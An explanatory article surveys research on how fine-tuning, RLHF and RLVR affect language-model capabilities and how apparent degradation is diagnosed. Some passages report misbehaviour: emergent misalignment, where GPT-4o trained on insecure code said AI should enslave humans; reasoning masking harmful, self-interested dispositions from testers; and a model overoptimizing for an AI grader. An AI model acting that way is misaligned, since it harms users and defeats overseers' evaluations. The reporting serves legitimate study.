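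The lesson of LIMA doesn't extend to every skill. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), models trained on written-out reasoning kept improving as the training set grew from 1,000 to 500,000 examples, even when the examples were chosen at random. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained to carry out tasks with tools, and its success rate on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 26.3% with 31,600 examples to 39.7% with 100,000. Quality mattered too. With 10,000 examples from each, the project's dataset gave a success rate of 24.3% and a rival dataset gave 9.3%. A model may need few examples to pick up a style but many to learn long procedures, and expert examples of those are expensive.

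The results above compare trained models only with each other, but *STORM-BORN* (2025) also compares a fine-tuned model with its starting point. After training on about 2,000 unchecked, machine-generated mathematical derivations, Llama 2 7B solved 5.2% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, down from 8.0% before. Training on 100 carefully selected derivations instead raised the score to 8.8%. The loss didn't appear on every measure, and a model this weak at mathematics is a poor guide to newer ones.

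### Wrong examples that still help

Studies of incorrect examples seem to contradict one another. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers in specialised fields. When only 10% of the examples were wrong, the fine-tuned model did much worse than the original GPT-4o on technical performance and safety. The paper recommends avoiding unnecessary fine-tuning unless the data is sure to be good.

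In several experiments on mathematical reasoning, poor training data did far less harm. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned from the written reasoning of a smaller model. It scored 53.5% after training only on reasoning that led to correct answers and 50.3% after training only on reasoning that led to wrong ones. A Qwen2.5-Math-7B model improved from 30.7% to 43.8% after training only on a much weaker model's reasoning that led to wrong answers. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports similarly small differences on mathematics, science and programming tests.

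*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports another such result, in which training on 1,000 unfiltered pieces of reasoning beat training on only the 421 with correct answers, by 50.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2025. This result is weaker than it looks, because the lead amounts to only two problems and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), training on correct examples alone worked better for easy tasks, by 4.78 points on AIME 2024, but mixing in incorrect ones worked better for hard tasks, by 1.66 points.

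The type of mistake probably explains much of the conflict. A long piece of reasoning can have a single slip that spoils the result, yet still contain thousands of sound words about how to break up a problem and check each step. The loss covers every word, so most of what the model learns is useful. A short piece of wrong advice contains much less worth copying. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment that fits this explanation, in which disrupting the structure of the reasoning did more damage than corrupting its content. The models also started at different levels. The Qwen models had a lot to gain from learning to reason at length, whereas GPT-4o already gave nearly perfect answers on the tests.

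### True facts that lead to false answers

Accurate examples can also harm a model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first checked what the model already knew by collecting 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, and sorted the known facts into three groups by how reliably the model produced them.

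They then trained the model on sets of examples of equal size, each from one group, and tested it on other questions. In one condition, they stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, usually after five to ten passes through the data. In the other, they made 50 passes.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
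|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The last column shows degradation. Before fine-tuning, the model's most likely answer to each of these test questions was right in all ten checks. After 50 passes through true but unfamiliar facts, it answered almost half of them wrongly. The experiment can't show whether the knowledge was gone from the weights or the model had stopped using it.

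Gekhman and colleagues also mixed known and unknown facts in different proportions. If $K$ and $U$ are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown facts the model has learned to answer, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

The model learned known facts quickly and unknown ones slowly, so early stopping prevented most of the harm. The harm also spread to kinds of questions not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues think the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge didn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later evidence that newly learned names become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

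Removing the unknown facts prevented the harm without reducing peak accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. But it answered only 36.3% of all the questions correctly, so it also declined some that it would have got right. The study used one model and short factual questions, and did not test long answers.

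### How learning one task damages another

The model uses the same weights for all its skills, so changing them for one task also affects others. Suppose $L_A$ is the loss on the task in training and $L_B$ the loss on another task. After a small update with learning rate $\eta$, the second loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

The gradients $\nabla L_A$ and $\nabla L_B$ point in the directions in which each loss rises fastest. Training on the first task improves the second if the gradients point in similar directions, and makes it worse if they point in opposing directions. The developer only measures and reduces $L_A$, so nothing in the training stops $L_B$ from rising. Researchers call a large drop in performance on the second task catastrophic forgetting.

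InstructGPT's "alignment tax" was a loss of this kind. To mix in pretraining text, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

$$\text{expected reward} - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(\text{pretraining text})\right]$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly training rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text. With this reward added, the model beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test HellaSwag but still did worse on the reading and translation tests. A much stronger KL penalty did not repair the losses, probably because training calculates the penalty only on answers to its own prompts, and few of InstructGPT's prompts were like these tests. Such losses can happen even when every human judgement is right.

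*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) found that models forgot more when fine-tuning moved them further from the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. This held for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning matched supervised fine-tuning's performance on the new task with a smaller divergence, so it caused less forgetting.

Two fine-tuned models can be equally accurate but differ in how far they have moved from the original model. Suppose the original answers a question correctly in its own style 10% of the time and in a textbook's style 0.1% of the time, and its other answers are wrong. If training makes it always give the correct answer in its own style, the KL divergence from the original is $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$. If training makes it always give the correct answer in the textbook's style, the divergence is $\log(1/0.001)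 \approx 6.9$, three times as large. Reinforcement learning favours the solution closer to the original because it can only reward answers that the model already writes, while supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever the examples contain.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation with four training methods on science questions. Two methods learned from the current model's own answers and two from a fixed set, and one method in each pair also penalised bad answers. Learning from the model's own answers reduced forgetting, while penalising bad answers made no important difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for several tasks and model families, and reports that the KL penalty was not the main reason either. It also suggests a remedy that takes less compute, fine-tuning on answers sampled from the model at the start of each pass through the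 data.

Despite these findings, reinforcement learning can still harm a model when the rewards are wrong. A Llama model's science score fell when it was trained with noisy mathematics rewards. Models also forget when the feedback is good, but bad feedback can change a model just as much without teaching it anything useful.

### Less varied answers

RLHF also makes a model's answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues showed this in 2023 by comparing supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarising and on following instructions. The RLHF models performed better on prompts unlike those in training, but their answers to any one prompt varied much less.

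This can also happen when the feedback is accurate. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 55% of the time, and the original model gives both equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score is 0.2 points higher than B's. The model that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies A's odds against B by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ that is about 55, so A takes 98% of their combined probability. The reward model measured the raters' slight preference correctly, but training turned it into a near-certainty. Whether this counts as a loss depends on the use, since a user who wants ten story ideas needs more variety than one who wants the answer to a sum.

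A similar loss of variety underlies a dispute about reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models solved more of the problems when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues found that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and concluded that RLVR had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce but had not enabled them to find new ones.

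Suppose 80 of 100 problems are fairly easy and 20 are hard. The original model solves each easy problem on 30% of its attempts and each hard one on 2%. RLVR raises the success rate on the easy problems to 80% but lowers it on the hard ones to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Solved by the original model | Solved after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 64.0% |
| 9 | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

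The training greatly benefits a person who uses the model once per problem, but a developer who can sample hundreds of answers and check them automatically would be better off with the original model. The developer also needs the rare correct answers among those samples for further training, because GRPO can't reward a solution that the model never produces.

One objection is that allowing many attempts gives credit for guessing. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so even uniform random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a reply from 2025, therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer is correct and a language model judges the reasoning to be correct. By that measure, the RLVR model stayed ahead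 of its base model on recent AIME problems, even with many attempts. Guessing can't easily explain the programming results, though, because those solutions have to pass tests.

Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reports that a small model trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks could solve some problems that its starting version failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RLVR with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Zhu and Kang's results with correct labels are also evidence against a fixed limit. These results suggest that losing rare solutions is a common but avoidable effect of RLVR. It can occur even with correct labels, and wrong labels make it more likely.

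Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning. If they are right about ordinary RLVR, a developer who wants to extend a model's abilities will need good examples from elsewhere as well as more rewards.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a stranger side effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

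In this case the bad data caused the change. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code didn't behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the flaws alone weren't enough to cause the change; the assistant also had to give the harmful code to someone who hadn't asked for it. One explanation is that the model can fit such examples most easily by becoming more likely to act as a harmful character in general.

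*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* extends this finding to mixed data. As the share of incorrect examples grew, dangerous answers increased rapidly, especially when the errors were subtle. But the result depends on examples that are wrong in a harmful way. Neither a shortage of examples nor most harmless mistakes would produce it.

The damage may also take fairly little training to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour.

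### Using scarce feedback to repair the data

A developer with flawed examples and a limited number of comparisons can use the comparisons either to train the model or to improve the examples. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested both in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. Small models wrote the flawed examples, and other small models judged the comparisons. A larger model fine-tuned on the flawed examples did better than the small model that had written them, but much worse than one fine-tuned on correct examples, so further training had a lot of room to improve it.

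DPO brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. The cause appeared to be overoptimization. A weak KL penalty let the model exploit the judge's errors, and a strong one kept it too close to the flawed model it had started from. DPO did improve the model when the comparisons were always right.

The alternative, iterative label refinement, works as follows:

1. Divide the examples into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
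2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing example.
4. Replace an example if the judge prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the set per round.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model again on the revised set.

Each model answers only unfamiliar prompts because it might otherwise repeat the mistakes it just learned. Each round of training also restarts from the pretrained model, so errors in one round's weights don't carry over to the next.

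The method can succeed with a poor judge. Let $a$ be the share of existing examples that are right, $m$ the share of new answers that are right, and $c$ the chance that the judge chooses correctly when only one of the two is right. If mistakes in the examples and the new answers are independent, a round of comparisons without the 15% limit changes the share of correct examples by

$$c\,(1-a)\,m - (1-c)\,a\,(1-m)$$

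With $a = 0.4$, $m = 0.5$ and a judge who is right 60% of the time, the share of correct examples rises by 10 percentage points. If 60% of the examples had already been correct, the same judge would not raise the share, because there would be fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose. For the share to keep rising, the model's answers must improve along with the data, or the judge must be better.

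Label refinement beat DPO in all four set-ups where both the examples and the comparisons were unreliable. These set-ups covered school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, and the largest used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Label refinement needed the comparisons, because performance declined when the model's answers replaced examples without the judge's input, possibly through a form of model collapse. When both the examples and the comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well and label refinement was unnecessary.

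Ye and colleagues also tried label refinement with workers under time pressure, who spent one or two minutes writing each of 1,000 answers, then 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison. Over two rounds, label refinement improved the model more than DPO did. One worker had described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation. The workers replaced fewer examples in the second round, perhaps because the model's answers had become harder to judge or were no longer clearly better.

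The study didn't test PPO with a separate reward model, which could behave differently. People in a hurry also make different mistakes from experts working at the limit of their knowledge. A judge who consistently prefers a certain kind of wrong answer would add more of those answers to the data.

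## Why a model can seem less capable when its abilities are intact

Unlike researchers who fine-tune a small model, people who use a commercial chatbot usually don't know what changed and can't test the model before and after. When the chatbot's answers seem worse, the cause could be new weights, a server fault, a different setting or the users' own rising expectations. Only new weights involve training, and even those can change what a model does by default without removing any of its abilities.

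### The prime-number test of 2023

The best-known case is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of their study, they asked each model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The prompt told the model to think step by step and then answer yes or no. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

A score of 2.4% on yes-or-no questions is odd, because a model that knew nothing and guessed at random would get about half of them right. The explanation is that all 500 numbers were prime. Suppose a model ignores the number and answers "prime" with probability $s$. Its accuracy is $s$ on primes and $1-s$ on composites (numbers that aren't prime), so on an equal mix it is

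$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $s$. The table applies this to two imaginary models with no skill at all.

| How often the model answers "prime" | Accuracy on primes | Accuracy on composites | Accuracy on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 50% |
| 2.4% | 2.4% | 97.6% | 50% |

A change of default answer from "prime" to "not prime" is therefore enough to reproduce the headline result.

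Narayanan and Kapoor tested this explanation in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They gave the models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes of about 29 or more, so the last digit could not show that a number was composite. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 switched the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were about equally bad at the task, and suggested that fine-tuning might have included more questions about one kind of number than the other.

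They also noticed that the March version often only appeared to work through the steps. It would list every possible divisor of a number and then say, without dividing, that none of them worked. In an example from the original study, the model wrote that 4,323 divided by 3 is 1,441 "with a remainder" and went on to call the number prime, although there is no remainder.

The later version of the study added 500 composites to the 500 primes, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Giving the same answer every time would score 50% on this balanced test, so a different default answer can't explain the fall by itself, and the March version must have recognised some composites. Many of the composites were easy, because the researchers drew them at random. Between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and a model that called only those composite would score 91%. If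 the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, an overall score of 84% means that it recognised about 70% of the composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded all the easy composites, which is why they saw no skill in either version.

By June the model had mostly stopped writing out its steps. On the original test, its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4, just enough for "[No]". Another test in the study, which asked the models to count "happy" numbers in a short range, shows how much this mattered. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Without a request for step-by-step reasoning, the June version was slightly more accurate than the March version (32.0% versus 27.0%). Adding that request raised the March version's accuracy to 83.6%, but the June version's only to 35.2%. This suggests that the model had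 lost the habit of writing out its steps more than its ability to do arithmetic, although users who relied on that habit did get worse answers.

### Formats and instructions

The programming test had a similar flaw. Each version wrote Python solutions to 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a practice site, and the researchers submitted the raw output for automatic grading. The share of GPT-4's solutions that passed fell from 52% to 10% in the June version. That version had begun to wrap its code in the formatting symbols that chat windows use to display code, and the grading program couldn't run code with those symbols included.

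Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the first version of the study for not checking whether the code was correct. The later version checked this after removing the extra text, and found that the June model solved 70% of the problems while the March model still solved 52%. With only 50 problems, the standard error of that 18-point gain is nearly 10 points, so the evidence of improvement is weak. But there was no collapse of the kind the raw figures had suggested.

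Formatting could also produce an apparent gain. The researchers connected GPT-4 to a program that searches Wikipedia to answer complicated questions, and its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but the program couldn't read it because it wasn't in the required format.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou argue that much of the decline came from GPT-4 following instructions less well. Some of their evidence exaggerates the problem. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version capitalised the first letter. Their test of combined instructions is more convincing. The two versions differed by at most 4 points on three simple formatting instructions given separately, but the June version did 24 points worse when asked both to remove quotation marks and to add a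 comma to each word.

Other changes are harder to attribute to formatting. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. It also answered only 22.1% of a set of opinion questions, down from 97.6%, often replying instead that an AI has no personal opinions. This change in behaviour may have been deliberate.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, much as the LIMA study did, that a model's capabilities come from pretraining. Pretraining is too expensive to repeat for each update, so capabilities should stay much the same between versions. This is a sensible starting assumption, but a particular model may still have lost capabilities, because fine-tuning can make a model forget.

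Nobody outside OpenAI established the cause. The company declined to comment on the study to Scientific American, though it had acknowledged in a July blog update that some tasks might get worse even as most of its measures improved. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, guessed that new safety limits might have made the model less talkative about prime numbers, or that low-quality training data might have made its mathematical answers less detailed. The second guess is close to the claim about poor feedback.

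### Faults outside the weights

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has twice published the causes of a decline that users had noticed. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that run the models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to products, chiefly the programming tool Claude Code.

| Dates | What happened | What users got |
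|---|---|---|
| 5 August – 18 September 2025 | The system sent some short requests to servers configured for very long texts | Worse answers to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour |
| 25 August – 2 September 2025 | A wrong setting on some servers made unsuitable tokens more likely | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| 25 August – 12 September 2025 | New code triggered a compiler bug that could discard the most probable token | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5, and possibly from Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
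| 4 March – 7 April 2026 | Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium | Faster answers that seemed less intelligent |
| 26 March – 10 April 2026 | After an idle hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| 16 – 20 April 2026 | New standing instructions limited the length of Claude Code's messages | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

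None of these faults was in the model's weights, unlike the one in the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Anthropic fixed them by changing the software, settings or instructions. These accounts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the company also admits to several decisions that didn't reflect well on it.

The symptoms are what one might expect from bad training, and they were harder to trace because several faults occurred at once. In 2025 each fault affected different models and machines at different rates, so some people complained while others saw nothing wrong. Even a rare fault can affect many people. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 50 has a 33% chance of encountering the fault. The routing fault also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people using Claude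 Code during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. In 2026, the company tested the length limits for several weeks and also found no problem. It detected the 3% drop only when it removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. An unrelated experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the deletion bug in most of Anthropic's own sessions.

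Such faults can also contaminate feedback. If a developer trains on user ratings, thumbs-down ratings given during a server fault will penalise answers for errors that the model's weights didn't cause.

Users often can't tell which model answered them. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* (2026) reports a poll by the magazine Android Authority in which more than 60% of over 1,200 voters said that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. The voters were self-selected readers, and the poll didn't measure Gemini's performance. The article adds that the Gemini app can choose a model automatically, and that paying users who reach certain limits may continue with a lighter one. Some users could therefore get worse answers without any model having changed, though the article stresses that nobody has shown this to be the cause.

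### Votes on models that never changed

People may also become harder to please. During the 2023 dispute, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote on his blog that he thought it more likely that users were seeing more of GPT-4's flaws because the novelty had worn off. This explanation is hard to test on an ordinary product because the model, the users and their questions can all change at once.

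*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the public records of Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, read answers from two models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". They learn the models' names only after voting. The study covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, either dated releases that the company had promised not to change or models with published weights. It excludes product names if the model behind them could change.

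The researchers compared each of the 2,231 pairs of models only with itself at other times. For a vote on pair $p$ in month $t$, they estimated

$$P(\text{both bad}) = \alpha_p + \beta\,t$$

where $\alpha_p$ absorbs how good the two models are and $\beta$ is the monthly change. The estimate of $\beta$ was 1.71 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.18, and on average 17.1% of votes were "both are bad". Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

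Meanwhile, the models on the site were improving fast. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

Voters' preferences between models were much steadier than their standards. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend over seven months in 2024, to within about 2 points. That share had fallen in 2023, when there were few votes and a small set of early models, so the evidence for a stable ranking comes only from 2024.

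The rise could have come from harder questions, changes in how companies ran the models, or changes to the website. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility:

| Votes included or factor controlled for | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| Controls for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 points |
| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 points |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic releases only | 1.41 points |
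| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 points |
| Comparisons only between changes to the website | 1.03 to 2.61 points |

They also tracked individual voters by network address. Each voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month on average, and by 2.30 points when judging the same pair at least a month later, so a changing mix of voters can't explain the whole rise in standards. Voters who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each later month. Seeing a strong model didn't affect a voter's next vote, so standards seem to rise gradually with experience.

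The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Only 8 of the 40 models checked kept a stable answer length, and the rise was smaller for those models, so changes in how companies ran the others may account for part of it. Half of the votes concerned pairs with a history of about two months or less, so the long trend combines many short ones. The month-by-month estimates give a total rise of 17.8 points by August 2024, or about 1.2 a month, and the rise was 1.10 points a month for pairs with at least six months of votes.

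The records also contain no text, so nobody could check whether two voters had asked the same question. The difficulty tags don't show whether a question concerned recent events. A model with fixed weights answers such questions less well as time passes, which could make the same voters harsher towards old models even if their standards hadn't changed. And Arena's visitors enjoy comparing chatbots, so the general public may become pickier more slowly. Despite these doubts, the rise appears in every language, for easy prompts and within the same voters, so it is hard to treat complaints alone as evidence that a model has changed.

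### What rising standards do to training

A moving standard affects ratings of single answers much more than comparisons. Suppose an answer has quality $q$ and the rater's standard is $r$, and use the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q-r)}}$$

When raters compare two answers, their standard cancels out because only the difference in quality between the answers counts. In this invented example, an old model's answers have a quality of 1.6 and a newer model's have 2.2, while the raters' standard rises from 0 to 1.2 over a year.

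| | Accepted in year 1 | Accepted in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 83% | 60% |
| New model | 90% | 73% |

Raters who compare the two models prefer the new one 65% of the time in either year. But a developer who collected ratings of the old model in year 1 and the new one in year 2 would see acceptance fall from 83% to 73%. A reward model fitted to both sets of ratings could score the old model's style higher, and training against it would push the language model back towards that style. This error is systematic, so collecting more ratings on the same schedule won't remove it.

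The danger applies to methods that learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions or from ratings out of five. It applies less to DPO and to reward models trained on pairs, provided the same rater sees both answers together. An A/B test is also fairly safe, because users judge both versions in the same week. But a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good enough, so a team that needs to know this still needs absolute ratings.

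Chen and colleagues suggest recording the date of such ratings and having people judge some unchanged models at the same time. They tested this on 18 models, 17 of which appeared to be getting significantly worse. After they subtracted the monthly drift measured on other models, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer may not want to remove all the drift, since users who have come to need better answers are right to ask for them. In that case the old ratings are out of date, just as comparisons of an early model's answers are.

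### Finding the cause

Testing whether a model has degraded starts with holding everything else constant, which means using a dated version, recording the sampling settings and reasoning effort, and sending exactly the same prompts, including any standing instructions. If the model behaves as before when a program calls it directly, but worse in the app, the fault is probably in the product. This comparison would have revealed the Claude Code problems of 2026, which didn't affect direct access through Anthropic's programming interface, but not the faults of 2025, which did. For the 2025 faults, running the same weights on another company's servers would have helped, because two of the three occurred only on Anthropic's own service.

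If the test uses yes-or-no questions, half should have the answer "yes" and half "no", with easy and hard cases of each. The scoring should distinguish wrong answers from correct ones given in an unexpected format.

The next step is to run the unchanged model twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test, because any difference between the runs is ordinary variation. On the 2023 study's opinion questions, two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. The March and June versions disagreed with each other on 27%, which is far too large a difference to be chance.

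Detecting smaller changes takes many questions. If a model gets 80% right and each version answers a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a drop of 3 points, like the one Anthropic found, would be easy to miss. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take about 1,400 questions per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same ones. Kaplan recommends that studies finding no change also report how large a change they could have missed. He found that most of the noise in his own tests came from variation in the model's answers, not from the AI judge, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge.

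If the difference is real, the tester can check whether the ability is still there. The tester can first try different prompts, especially ones that ask for worked steps or give an example of the format, and then have the model attempt each problem many times. A model whose success rate has fallen from 60% to 10% still has an 88% chance of solving a problem at least once in 20 attempts, which would suggest that the skill is less likely to appear but hasn't vanished. Repeated attempts work as a test only when the answers are hard to guess. On the prime-number test, a model that sometimes said yes and sometimes said no would soon get every question right by chance.

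Brief retraining is a stronger test. If a few hundred examples restore a skill that took far more training to acquire, the model had probably kept most of it. OpenAI similarly reversed emergent misalignment with a few hundred harmless examples, although this concerned behaviour rather than skill. The retraining examples should cover different problems from those in the final test. Giving the same retraining to a similar model that never had the skill can help show whether the examples are restoring the skill or teaching it from scratch.

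Test settings can make a model seem changed when it isn't, but they can also hide a real change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved as though all the advice had been correct, even when three quarters of it was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights showed a steady shift towards harmful and self-interested answers. A tester should therefore try both settings. The experiment used small models and measured their attitudes, so reasoning may not hide a loss of skill in the same way.

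The last step, which usually only the developer can take, is to compare the weights saved immediately before and after the feedback update, on the same servers with the same settings. If the later version does worse with every prompt, over many samples and after brief retraining, the update probably damaged the ability. To show that scarce or inaccurate feedback was responsible, the developer would have to repeat the update with better feedback and find no damage. Meta came close to this design with three models that differed only in how much the reward counted users' heart reactions.

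The results point to different causes:

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The app does worse, but direct access to the same version doesn't | A product setting, standing instructions or automatic choice of model |
| The same weights do worse on some servers or on some days | A fault in running the model |
| People now give lower ratings to saved answers they once accepted | Rising standards |
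| New weights do worse with the usual prompt but not with others | A change in default behaviour |
| New weights do worse under every condition, and brief retraining doesn't help | A loss of capability |

### Rising scores across different models

The best models improved throughout the period of these complaints. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch AI puts the leading model's score at about 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. This trend would be very hard to explain if a shortage of good feedback were making AI models worse in general.

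The trend can't rule out that some individual models got worse, because the index follows the best score at each date. If one company's update lowers the leading model's score from 150 to 145 while a competitor releases a model that scores 155, the best score still rises by 5 points. A loss during a new model's own training can also go unnoticed. If better pretraining adds 20 points and careless feedback training removes 3, the company reports a gain of 17. A combined score may also rise while one skill declines, or while the model becomes less pleasant to use.

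OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, drew complaints of the last kind. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that most feedback on it has been negative. He thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader would score highly, which would be a form of overoptimization. Sam Altman also said OpenAI had more work to do to make its models nice to work with. But Mowshowitz is judging a finished product from outside, and neither high benchmark scores nor user complaints can show what the model was like before its feedback training.
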